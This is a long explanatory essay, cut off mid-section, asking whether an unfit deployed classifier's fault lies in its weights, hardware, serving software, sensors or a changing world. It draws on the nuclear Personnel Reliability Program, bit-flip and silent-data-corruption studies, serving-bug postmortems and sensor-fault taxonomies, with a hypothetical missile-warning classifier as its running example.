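# When a deployed classifier is unfit, is the fault in the model, its sensors or its environment?

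## What does a fitness check examine, and what would it examine in a classifier?

A fitness-for-duty check is a procedure for deciding whether a person with a dangerous job can safely keep doing it. The United States checks people who work with nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which examines their health, conduct, state of mind and skill. Machines, including classifiers, now do some of the sorting and recognizing that people in dangerous jobs used to do. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier is unfit when it isn't reliable enough, under present conditions, for the duty its owners approved it for.

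That definition doesn't specify where the fault lies. When a missile officer becomes unfit, the fault is in the officer, more or less by definition, but a classifier may become unfit because of a fault in the program, in the sensor that supplies its data, or in the software between the two, or because the world no longer resembles its training examples.

### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

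The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022. The department, now called the Department of War, still listed that version as current in July 2026 in its official *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The program covers two grades of position. A critical position combines access to a weapon with the technical knowledge to misuse it, or gives its holder a means of causing a launch. Bomber pilots and missile crews hold such positions. A controlled position involves access without that knowledge, or armed guard duty. The program does not cover clerks and cooks in the same unit.

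A certifying official does most of the work and must have enough personal contact with subordinates to judge them continually. Before certifying anyone, the official checks the candidate's security clearance and background investigation, reads the personnel file, gets a medical opinion on the health records, and holds a personal interview. Drug testing is mandatory. The candidate must be dependable, mentally alert, emotionally stable and technically proficient enough for the particular duty, and must have integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The candidate must also be able to adjust to changes in the working environment, including emergencies. The manual leaves the decision to the official's "overall common sense judgment" of the whole person, with no points system.

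Evaluation continues after certification. The certifying official watches performance on duty and behavior off duty, and members of the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Medical staff tell the official about treatment, medication or short-term stress that may impair performance. Members undergo a new background investigation every five years. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which adds that service's rules to the manual, requires certified military personnel to take a drug test every calendar year.

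If something looks wrong, the official can suspend the person, removing them from nuclear duties without starting to revoke their certification. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a maximum of one year. The official must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete, and must at least suspend anyone who has an alcohol-related incident.

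Decertification is more serious and applies to someone who no longer meets the standards. The certifying official gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a higher-level reviewing official examines every case. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the permanent record. Decertification is mandatory for certain findings, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, the loss of a security clearance, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person.

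Even then, a person can return if the reason for their removal no longer exists. The head of the military department or agency must approve the return, and the person must repeat the initial screening. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, follow a year of aftercare without lapses, and pass a psychological evaluation.

These procedures make sense only if a person's own condition can change. Background investigations go out of date because people change. Suspension exists because some conditions are temporary, and reinstatement exists because even serious ones sometimes end. The clearest example is an Air Force rule for certified people who spend more than 60 days on leave or deployment and can't be evaluated during that time. They can return to nuclear duty only after an interview and a screening of their personnel and health records. A similar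 rule applies to reservists after 75 days without nuclear duty or training. The screening is required even when nobody suspects a problem, because a person can fall ill, run up debts or start drinking in two months.

One ground for mandatory removal is having ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. This seems not to fit, because past use can't change, but the worry is presumably that a flashback would change the person's state at some later, unpredictable moment, perhaps on duty.

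The PRP has little to do with the equipment a person uses. The Department of War lists separate manuals for the safety of nuclear weapon systems and, since December 2024, for operational testing of systems that use artificial intelligence. For people the separation works reasonably well. An officer whose display breaks is still sound, and can notice that the picture makes no sense, telephone another station, and ask for a repair. The PRP manual relies on some of these abilities when it makes adaptability a criterion. An ordinary classifier can do none of these things unless engineers build further systems around it, so its reliability depends much more directly on the source of its input.

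### What a classifier is, and a running example

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the learned numbers in those steps. During training, developers run the network on many examples labeled with the correct class, measure how far off its answers are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times, then test the network on labeled examples that they kept out of training. If the error rate is low enough for the job, they deploy the network, which means using it on new, unlabeled inputs.

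After deployment the weights normally stay as they were. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the input and $\hat{y}$ for the class that comes out:

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$$

Barring hardware and serving faults, a classifier with the same $\theta$ and the same $x$ will give the same answer next year as it does today. The Air Force's 60-day rule therefore has no direct counterpart here. A weights file doesn't change while it sits on a disk for 60 days, and an engineer can confirm this in seconds by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one recorded on the day of approval.

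The error rate is another matter. It is the probability of a wrong answer over the inputs that actually occur:

$$R_{\text{now}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{now}}}\left[f_\theta(x) \neq y\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $p_{\text{now}}$ is the present distribution, meaning how often each combination of input and correct class turns up. The test before deployment measured the same quantity under an older distribution. So $R_{\text{now}}$ can rise while $\theta$ stays fixed, and a perfect match of checksums says nothing about whether it has. (For a serious duty a single error rate is too crude anyway, since a missed launch and a false alarm have very different costs. But the point holds for each kind of error separately.)

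The running example is a hypothetical classifier that labels heat sources detected by an infrared satellite as either missile launches or harmless. The harmless class includes wildfires, burning gas at oil fields, and sunlight glinting off high clouds.

No public record shows a classifier like this in service. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated, with software helping to detect and track possible launches while human operators interpret the information and assess the threat. The software is being updated. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted new software for processing infrared satellite data, part of a ground system named FORGE. Space Operations Command, the Space Force organization above the squadron, described the new software as more automated. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE should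 also be supporting the 2nd Space Warning Squadron's round-the-clock mission by early 2027. Neither account mentions a neural network that labels heat sources as missiles.

Some projects come closer. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that, by Agahi's account, uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, has asked companies for AI tools that combine satellite, radar and other data into alerts with confidence scores. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed in September 2026. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the unit wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival and preferably within two. In the request,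 the unit also said that existing tools have difficulty keeping threat models current, a weakness that bears on fitness. But a request for tools is not evidence that anyone has fielded them. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of it. Classified systems may be further along.

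### From the world to the output

Between a hot object on the ground and a label on a screen there are five stages, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The world: the physical scene itself, say a rocket plume or a forest fire. Here the trouble might be a type of rocket that didn't exist when the developers collected their training data.
2. The sensor: the telescope and detector that turn infrared light into electrical readings. The detector may have lost sensitivity with age.
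3. The input pipeline: the hardware and software that carry, convert and prepare the readings. In the example it corrects for known bad pixels, subtracts the background, cuts out a small image around each hot spot and scales its brightness. A software update might apply the wrong scale.
4. The model: the network with its weights. The file might be corrupt, or simply the wrong version.
5. The output: the label and its score, on their way to an operator or another program. The label might arrive late, or end up attached to the wrong place on the map.

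In symbols, if $w$ is the scene, $s$ the sensor and $g$ the pipeline, then

$$x = g(s(w)), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$$

The model receives only $x$, a single grid of numbers. Events in the world, the sensor and the pipeline can all affect those numbers, but $x$ includes no record of how each stage affected them.

Applied literally to a classifier, the PRP would examine only the model stage, confirming that the weights are the approved ones and perhaps rerunning the original test. Both checks are sensible, but a classifier could pass them every day while its satellite's detector slowly lost sensitivity, because the stored test images were taken when the detector was new.

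### How a novelty detector works

A novelty detector monitors incoming data and flags inputs unlike the training data, a task known in the technical literature as out-of-distribution detection. There are many designs, and one of the simplest uses an input's distance from the training data.

Suppose that two numbers describe each heat source, its duration and its peak brightness, each scaled so that its typical spread in the training data is 1. Every training example is then a point on a plane. The detector computes a new heat source's novelty score by measuring its distance to the nearest training example. If the nearest training example lies at (2.0, 3.0) and the new source at (2.3, 3.4), the score is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. If the new source lies at (5.0, 7.0) and the nearest training example is still (2.0, 3.0), the score is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

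Engineers usually choose the threshold for raising a flag by scoring ordinary inputs that weren't used in training and picking a value that most of them stay under. Suppose 95% of them score below 1.2, and the engineers set the threshold there. The check would pass the heat source that scored 0.5 and flag the one that scored 5. It would also flag about one ordinary heat source in twenty. A satellite that recorded 10,000 heat sources a day would produce about 500 flags on a day when nothing had changed. A higher threshold would reduce that number but let more strange inputs through.

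Many practical detectors for images measure distances between the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Few measure distances between raw pixels. Others derive a score from how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the classes. All of these detectors reduce an input to one number and use a threshold on that number to decide whether to flag the input.

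This looks like a fitness check for machines. It runs all the time, as continuing evaluation does. It doesn't require knowing the right answer, which matters in missile warning, where the answer may become certain too late to be useful. A flag can also work like a suspension, in which the system withholds the classifier's label and passes the case to a person, without anyone having to withdraw the classifier permanently.

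The comparison is weaker than it looks because the PRP examines the officer, while a novelty detector, even one that reads the network's activations, responds to the input. An unusual input doesn't make the classifier unfit. A launch brighter than any in the training data might score 5 and still get the correct label, while a familiar-looking image might get the wrong one. The certifying official can also ask a person why something is unusual and weigh the explanation, but a score of 5 comes with no explanation, and a new rocket and a miscalibrated detector can both produce it.

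Agahi suggests that AI could examine sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a malfunction, and that operators could use it to recognize when a warning comes from a faulty sensor rather than a real threat. Novelty detectors find unusual patterns, but concluding that a sensor is faulty requires further evidence, because a real attack would probably look unusual too.

### The ways in which conditions can shift

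Researchers sort changes between training and use by which part of the statistics moves. The joint distribution of inputs and correct classes factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur, and $p(y)$ describes how often each class occurs. The conditional term $p(y \mid x)$ describes which class is correct for a given input, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes what members of a given class look like.

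Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, $p(x)$, while the relationship between inputs and correct labels, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on winter data, and in summer hot bare ground fills the background of many images. Launches and fires should still be labeled as before, but the network may do badly on backgrounds it rarely met in training. Covariate shift caused by the instrument or recording method is called acquisition shift. A replacement satellite in a lower orbit, for example, would show the same plume larger and sharper. Degraded instruments fit the definition of covariate shift less neatly than new ones. If a detector degrades so far that a launch and a gas flare yield identical numbers, the correct label for those numbers is no longer what it was, so strictly speaking $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too.

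Prevalence shift is a change in how often each class occurs, $p(y)$, without a change in what each class looks like. If a classifier correctly labels 99% of launches and wrongly labels 1% of harmless heat sources as launches, the share of its alarms that are genuine depends on how common launches are. During a war, when one heat source in a hundred is a launch, half of the alarms are genuine. In peacetime, when one in ten thousand is a launch, only about 1% are. An operator who trusted the alarms in peacetime as much as in wartime would be badly misled, even though the classifier's weights and the appearance of launches hadn't changed. Each image still looks familiar, so a detector that scores inputs one at a time won't detect the shift.

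New-class novelty, also called semantic shift, is the appearance of a kind of object that belongs to none of the trained classes. Sodders notes that Russia and China are developing hypersonic weapons, some of which glide and maneuver after the rocket burns out. Air friction heats such a glider. If the satellite picked up that heat, the classifier would label it either a missile launch or a harmless source, because those are its only two labels. Both would be wrong, but the classifier might still assign one with high confidence.

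Concept change is a change in the correct label for the same input. Suppose a country retires one of its missiles and sells it as a launcher for commercial satellites. The engine and plume are the same, but the correct label for an identical image changes from "missile launch" to "harmless source". The classifier now gets the image wrong, even though the input is familiar, the sensor is working and the weights match the approved file.

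## Can a model with fixed weights become unfit?

There is a simple argument that a model with fixed weights can't become unfit. If the weights $\theta$ are the ones its owners approved, then the classifier still computes the function $f_\theta$ that they approved. Running the same test on that function again would give the same result, so there is no reason to repeat it.

The logic is fine, but the argument takes four things for granted:

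- The weights in use are still the approved ones.
- The software that runs them really computes $f_\theta$.
- The original test covered the kinds of input that the classifier would later receive.
- The labels that counted as correct in the test are still the ones the owners want.

Each of these assumptions has failed in practice or in experiments.

### When the weights change after all

A weights file on a disk is stable, but to run a network, a computer copies the weights into working memory, where they may stay for weeks. Each weight is a short string of bits, and a physical disturbance can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) lists cosmic rays, temperature changes, voltage fluctuations and aging among the causes.

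The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it hits. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the mantissa, which holds the digits. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a weight of 0.05 changes it by less than 0.1%. If the top exponent bit flips instead, the weight is multiplied by $2^{16}$, to about 3,277, which can swamp the contribution of every other weight in its layer.

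In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) deliberately flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks, and measured the effect on five well-known image classifiers. They tried 50 positions for each flip and reported the worst result. A flip in the top exponent bit cut average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing among the 1,000 classes. Flips in the mantissa left it at 71.24%. These results come from a deliberate search for the worst case, and the same methods produced no flips on two other GPU models. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair single flips, would have prevented the damage. Systems with the affected GPU leave it off by default, and turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%.

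Error-correcting memory also doesn't help when a chip holds the right weights but multiplies them wrongly. Engineers call a hardware error silent data corruption when no log records it. Meta (2025), which runs AI hardware on a very large scale, put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and reported that a device may begin to fail its checks only after months of use. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) examined AI chips already known to be defective. The median chip produced about one wrong output every 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours). If errors arrive independently at that rate, a one-hour test would miss the defect about 99.9% of the time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that when bits flipped, more than one usually flipped at once.

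Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded a fault of this general sort as it happened. They put a small computer running an image classifier in a proton beam, to imitate radiation in space, and repeatedly showed it the same ten pictures in random order. In one block of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were right. The next 39 were all "bird", though none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The program kept answering every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the block began, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. Only the comparison with known answers exposed the fault. The fault took effect after the model had loaded, so a check of the weights at loading could not have caught it.

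It is still unknown what changed inside the computer, but it could have been the weights in memory, the chip's configuration, or the path that carried inputs and outputs. The beam was also far more intense than the radiation in an ordinary orbit, so the experiment is evidence of what such a fault looks like, but not of how often to expect one. If the missile classifier got stuck on one label, how often it was wrong would depend on the label. In the experiment, "bird" was wrong every time, but a missile classifier stuck on "harmless" would be right about almost every heat source until there was a launch.

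### When the software computes something else

$f_\theta$ is a formula, and the program that computes it determines how many digits to keep, in what order to add numbers and which shortcuts to take. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a paper on retraining large language models, warns that using the same weights isn't enough to reproduce the model users get, because another program may round or store intermediate numbers differently.

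Converting a trained network to run on other hardware often does no harm. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) put trained networks through several conversion tools. With 32-bit numbers, every converted image classifier made the same decision as the original on all 7,854 test images. To save memory, developers also convert networks to 8-bit integers, rounding each number to one of 256 levels. For two of the image classifiers, every 8-bit version lost accuracy, by between 2.57 and 55.35 percentage points. The choice of tool also mattered. From the same weights, one tool's 8-bit version changed 17% of the original decisions and another's changed 98%. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal failures that large, but only if someone ran it after the conversion.

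Language models show the same sensitivity. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and kept the weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware fixed. Accuracy on a set of school math problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Some of the variation came from default settings that anyone could correct, and the rest came from numerical shortcuts needed to serve the model quickly.

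A language model is a classifier of a sort, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unusually detailed account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, traced weeks of complaints in August and September 2025 to three faults in the infrastructure that serves the models.

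From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Separately, a wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

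The remaining fault involved a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the best token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers had worked around a symptom of this in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The equivalent in a classifier would be a network that computes the right scores and a program that discards the highest one. The fault was also erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

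Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly, it said, because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rare faults also have little effect on benchmark scores. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the score can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer goes from right to wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was most struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single components.

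### Checksums and known answers

The two direct checks are a checksum of the weights and a set of test inputs with known answers.

A checksum almost always reveals a damaged file or the wrong version, and it takes very little computation. But it covers only the copy it reads, at the moment of reading. If engineers compute it from the file on disk, it misses a bit that flips in working memory. Repeating it on the copy in memory helps, but that still checks only the stored numbers and not the arithmetic, so it would miss a compiler fault that makes the arithmetic wrong but leaves every weight intact.

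Engineers can extend the idea to some of the arithmetic, as *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its inputs by four weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17\\ 39\end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs add up to 56. The columns of weights add up to 4 and 6, and $4\times5+6\times6$ is also 56. If the chip had produced 49 in place of 39, the two totals would disagree. This check works on live inputs without anyone knowing the right label. It can't catch errors in steps that aren't matrix multiplications, such as picking the highest score, which is where Anthropic's compiler bug was.

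A known-answer test sends stored inputs through the running system and compares the labels with recorded ones. It checks the weights, the chip and the serving software together, and it caught the 39 false birds. However, it can miss rare changes. If a fraction $p$ of inputs would now get a different label, the chance that $n$ independently chosen test inputs all come out as before is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. So 7,854 matching images are still consistent with a disagreement rate of about 0.04%. For a satellite that records 10,000 heat sources a day, that could mean almost four changed labels daily.

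By the same formula, about 375 independent test requests would have had a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affected 0.8% of traffic. But with Anthropic's routing fault, requests weren't independent. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too, so a test program that began on a healthy server might have stayed on healthy ones.

Hardware faults are also hard to test for, because many of them depend on the exact values in the calculation and on the chip's temperature and voltage. As Meta points out, a test on fixed values establishes correctness only for those values. The choice of examples also matters, because a missile classifier stuck on "harmless" would pass a test set that contained no launches.

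A failed test also needs interpreting. *DiFR* (2025) took about half a million tokens from each of several companies that serve the same open language model and compared them with the output of a trusted local copy. Some companies' output clearly diverged, which could mean degraded service or a harmless difference in how the company formats a conversation before the model receives it.

### Gaps that were there from the start

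Neither check will find a weakness that the approved function always had, unless somebody thought to put it in the test set. A network gives some answer to every possible input, and a test samples only a few of them. Say the missile classifier gets 2% of familiar images wrong but 60% of images with hot bare ground in the background, and that its winter test contained no such images. In summer they make up a tenth of the input. The error rate is now

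$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 7.8\%$$

and to its operators the classifier seems to have deteriorated, although it would have made the same mistakes in winter if anyone had shown it those images.

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) measures how large such a gap can be. Its classifier is a neural network that locates a person in a mine from the magnetic field recorded by an ordinary smartphone. Ore distorts the Earth's field slightly differently in each stretch of tunnel, so a few seconds of readings can identify the stretch. In an old silver mine in Germany, two people carried three phones past 49 numbered markers, most about 25 meters apart. Each class was a marker combined with a walking direction, except for three markers that had no direction, which made 95 classes in total. The network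 predicted the class from up to 14 seconds of readings.

The team trained 112 network designs in three ways and scored them by precision (here, the share of correct predictions for each class, averaged over the classes). When they split the recordings at random into training and test data, the median precision was 0.992. The median fell to 0.797 when the test data came from a phone not used in training, and to 0.532 when both the phone and the person were new.

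The random split inflated the score so much because neighboring stretches of recording overlapped by as much as 99.86%, so most test examples had near copies in the training data. A developer who approved the network at 0.992 and then gave it to a new user would see its performance appear to collapse on the first day. At a second site, a former uranium mine, adding the phone's tilt and heading to the three magnetic readings raised precision by 0.01 in the random test but lowered it by 0.2 on a new phone, presumably because the network had learned how particular people held particular phones.

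### When the task moves

A classifier can also become unfit when the behavior its developers approved is no longer correct. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of clinical guidelines. When doctors revise the criteria for a disease, the correct diagnosis for the same measurements can change, but a network trained under the old criteria keeps applying them.

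Sometimes only part of a model's output stops being useful. Guan and colleagues cite research that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. Whether this makes them unfit depends on how they are used. A doctor could still use the ranking to decide whom to see first, but one who treats everybody above a 20% risk could no longer rely on the models.

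Known-answer tests are misleading here because the stored answers are out of date. For example, when a country sells a retired missile as a satellite launcher, the classifier still labels the stored image of its plume "missile launch". That label matches the answer key, so the test passes. To correct the key, someone has to learn that the missile's use has changed.

### Thirty-four months underground

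Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months after the original recordings and tested the same trained networks, unchanged. One person walked the accessible part of the mine twice with a phone that hadn't been on sale when the team gathered its training data. The team had used this person's earlier recordings only for testing, so the old and new results can be compared for the same walker. For the 63 networks that used the three components of the magnetic field, median precision went from 0.656 to 0.187, an apparent fall of 47 percentage points.

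Half of that fall comes from how the average was calculated. Only one loop of the mine, containing 42 of the 95 classes, was still open. A network can't make a correct prediction for a place that nobody visits, so each of the 53 missing classes counted as zero. Precision was 0.422 over the 42 remaining classes, but $0.422 \times 42/95 = 0.187$ over all 95, so the missing classes account for 23.5 points of the fall.

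The other 23.4 points are harder to divide between causes. The original markers were gone, so the team had to reconstruct their positions from planning documents and landmarks. Some predictions that were one segment off may have been right by the old markers. If predictions of an adjacent segment count as correct, precision rises to 0.636, which is 2.1 points below the original figure. On that basis, changes in the magnetic signatures account for between 2.1 and 23.4 points of the drop.

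The low end is hard to believe because it assumes that all of the improvement came from misplaced markers. The team estimated that random guessing would achieve about half the same gain under the looser rule. Many of the errors also weren't near misses, since the median wrong answer was four segments away. Platte and colleagues themselves defend only the upper bound.

Even the genuine part of the drop may not be entirely due to changes in the mine. The distortions that identify a place are around one microtesla or smaller, and the phones' own errors run from 0.1 to 0.45 microtesla. Nobody tracked the phones' calibration between the visits, and the Earth's field drifts over the years. Changes in the phones, the field and the tunnel would all have lowered the same score, and the study cannot separate their effects.

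About 18% of the predictions wrongly named places in the closed part of the mine. The precision of 0.422 doesn't count these errors because it covers only the open part. Even so, the leading networks met the study's own standard for use, which at its strictest was ten times better than chance. A rescue team might still not accept a system that is right less than half the time.

### What should the certificate cover?

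One objection is that the comparison with the Personnel Reliability Program fails. The program examines officers repeatedly because something in them may have changed, but nothing in $f_\theta$ changes. A flipped bit replaces the approved function with a different one, and a clean reload restores the approved one, which is impossible with an officer. The remedy for a compiler fault is a better compiler. If the network had a gap, the first test was too easy, and if the labels are out of date, the owners need to revise them. Guan and colleagues repeat medical researchers' phrase "AI aging" but attribute the decline to changes in the data. On this view, a classifier needs one thorough examination, followed by ordinary maintenance of everything around it.

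The opposing view is that nobody relies on $f_\theta$ by itself. Operators rely on the label on the screen, and the system that produces it changes as chips wear out and engineers update software. Meta runs one set of hardware tests across all its machines every 45 to 60 days, for much the same reason that the Air Force screens people who have been away for 60 days, which is that something may have gone wrong without anyone suspecting it. Memon and colleagues test the whole path from chip configuration to external memory. Platte and colleagues go further and define their measure as the precision of a frozen model under stated conditions (the phones, the person, the date and the site), so the model alone has no score to certify.

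Events at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 support this second view. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the products built around its models. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to be brief that reduced the score on one evaluation by 3%. The serving software was unaffected, so a certificate for the model and that software would have stayed valid while the coding tool got worse.

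If a certificate covered the chain strictly, every software update would void it, and repeating the full test each time would be expensive. The chain also begins in the outside world, which nobody can certify. A workable certificate would approve the missile classifier for a list of conditions, such as a particular satellite, particular software versions, and the seasons and missile types in the test data, and would require a new examination when any of them changed. Somebody would still have to notice the change, and a change in a foreign missile is much harder to notice than a new software version.

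The whole chain is still the right thing to certify when deciding whether to keep a classifier in service, because a wrong label does the same damage whichever part produced it. Repair, however, requires finding the faulty part, and a failed test of the whole chain doesn't identify it. A matching checksum can at least show in a few seconds that the stored weights haven't changed.

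## How do sensor faults, pipeline faults and real change differ?

If the weights are intact and the hardware computes correctly, a new fault must have entered earlier, through the world, the sensor or the input pipeline. If $r = s(w)$ is the sensor's raw reading of the scene $w$, the probability of a particular input $x$ is a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

$$p(x) = \sum_{w,\,r} p(w)\;p(r \mid w)\;p(x \mid r)$$

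Environmental novelty changes $p(w)$, which describes how often each scene occurs. Sensor degradation changes $p(r \mid w)$, so the same scene now gives a different reading. A pipeline fault changes $p(x \mid r)$, so the same reading reaches the model as different numbers.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. If the company gains many young customers, recorded activity may change even though age and activity are related as before. If activity changes while the mix of customers stays the same, the cause lies later in the causal chain or in an unrecorded influence.

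These definitions identify the link that changed, which may not be where the trouble began. In November 2018, infrared images from GOES-17, an American weather satellite, got worse. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Targets January to Declare GOES-17 Operational* (2018), an update to the camera's cooling-control software had caused a memory error. This was sensor degradation, because the same scene gave a different reading, but replacing the detector would not have fixed it.

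### What a faulty sensor does to its readings

Some faulty sensors shut down. Others keep running but send wrong data. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on finding broken sensors in smart homes, defines the five most common forms of this second kind of fault. Let $r(t)$ be the correct reading at time $t$ and $\tilde r(t)$ the one the sensor delivers. The descriptions below apply these definitions to the missile-warning satellite.

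- Outlier: a single reading outside the range expected at that moment, $\tilde r(t_0) = o$. One pixel flares in one frame and is normal in the next.
- Spike: a short run of readings that change much faster than they should, $\tilde r(t) = r(t) + \delta(t)$. A hot spot appears, brightens and vanishes within a few frames, rather like an explosion.
- Stuck value: a constant, $\tilde r(t) = c$. A pixel keeps the same brightness whatever passes beneath the satellite.
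- High noise: unusually large random fluctuations, $\tilde r(t) = r(t) + \epsilon(t)$. The picture becomes grainy, and dim plumes disappear in the grain.
- Drift: an error that grows slowly in one direction, $\tilde r(t) = r(t) + d(t - t_0)$. Every image looks normal, but the same gas flare seems slightly cooler each month.

Names for sensor faults aren't standard. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) models drift as a constant offset, which is reasonable over a window too short for a slow error to change much. Its spike lasts a single time step, which Borhani and colleagues would probably call an outlier. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, use "spike" for jumps at regular intervals. They also list saturation, where a reading reaches the top or bottom of its scale and stays there, and hysteresis, where a reading depends partly on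 earlier ones. An engineer comparing detection rates from different papers should first check the formula each paper uses for a fault.

Two further faults matter a good deal for an aging detector. *Fault Matters* (2019) defines an offset fault, which adds a constant to every reading, and a gain fault, which multiplies every reading by a constant:

$$\tilde r = \alpha + \beta r$$

Background subtraction removes a sensor offset but not a loss of gain. Suppose a plume reads 200 and the ground around it reads 20, in arbitrary units. After the pipeline subtracts the background, the difference is 180. An offset of 10 raises the readings to 210 and 30, but the difference is still 180, so the offset doesn't affect the classifier. If the detector instead loses a tenth of its sensitivity ($\beta = 0.9$), the readings become 180 and 18, and the difference falls to 162.

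Satellites provide real cases of most of these faults. NASA's *A Fire in the Middle of the Atlantic Ocean?* (2017) describes outliers in data from VIIRS, an infrared instrument that scientists use to map fires. The Earth's magnetic field is weak over South America and the South Atlantic, so energetic particles come unusually close to the planet there, and the detector registers some of them as heat. When the team first processed the data, it found several dozen "fires" a night in the open ocean. It then filtered out detections in this region that were weak, over water and short-lived, which left one or two false fires a night among thousands of real detections. The team did not filter harder because that would have started to delete real fires.

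GOES-17 shows high noise turning into saturation. Its cooling system never worked at full capacity, and around the equinoxes the sun warmed the detectors at night faster than the system could cool them. Warm detectors give off infrared light of their own. According to NOAA's *GOES-17 ABI Performance*, a page from the agency that runs the satellite, stripes and noise appeared first, and then the channels saturated. In the worst weeks some channels delivered a usable signal for only 16 to 17 hours a day. The trouble kept to a timetable, with the channels failing in the same order each day and the peak coming at about 13:00 to 13:30 UTC. Wildfires and missile launches keep no such timetable, so this regularity is good evidence of an instrument problem. (It isn't conclusive, since sunlight glinting off clouds also depends on the hour and the season.)

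### Marks that stay on the detector

An infrared detector is a grid of pixels, and a defect in one pixel stays in the same place in the grid. *Lightweight and Real-Time Infrared Image Processor Based on FPGA* distinguishes dead pixels, which respond too weakly and appear as black dots, from overheated pixels, which respond too strongly and appear as white dots. White dots cause more trouble for missile warning because real targets can be just as small. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a thousand papers, describes targets of one to a few tens of pixels with hardly any shape.

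Movement helps to separate the two. Let $F(p)$ be the fixed error of pixel $p$ and $S_t(p)$ the part of frame $t$ that comes from the scene:

$$I_t(p) = S_t(p) + F(p)$$

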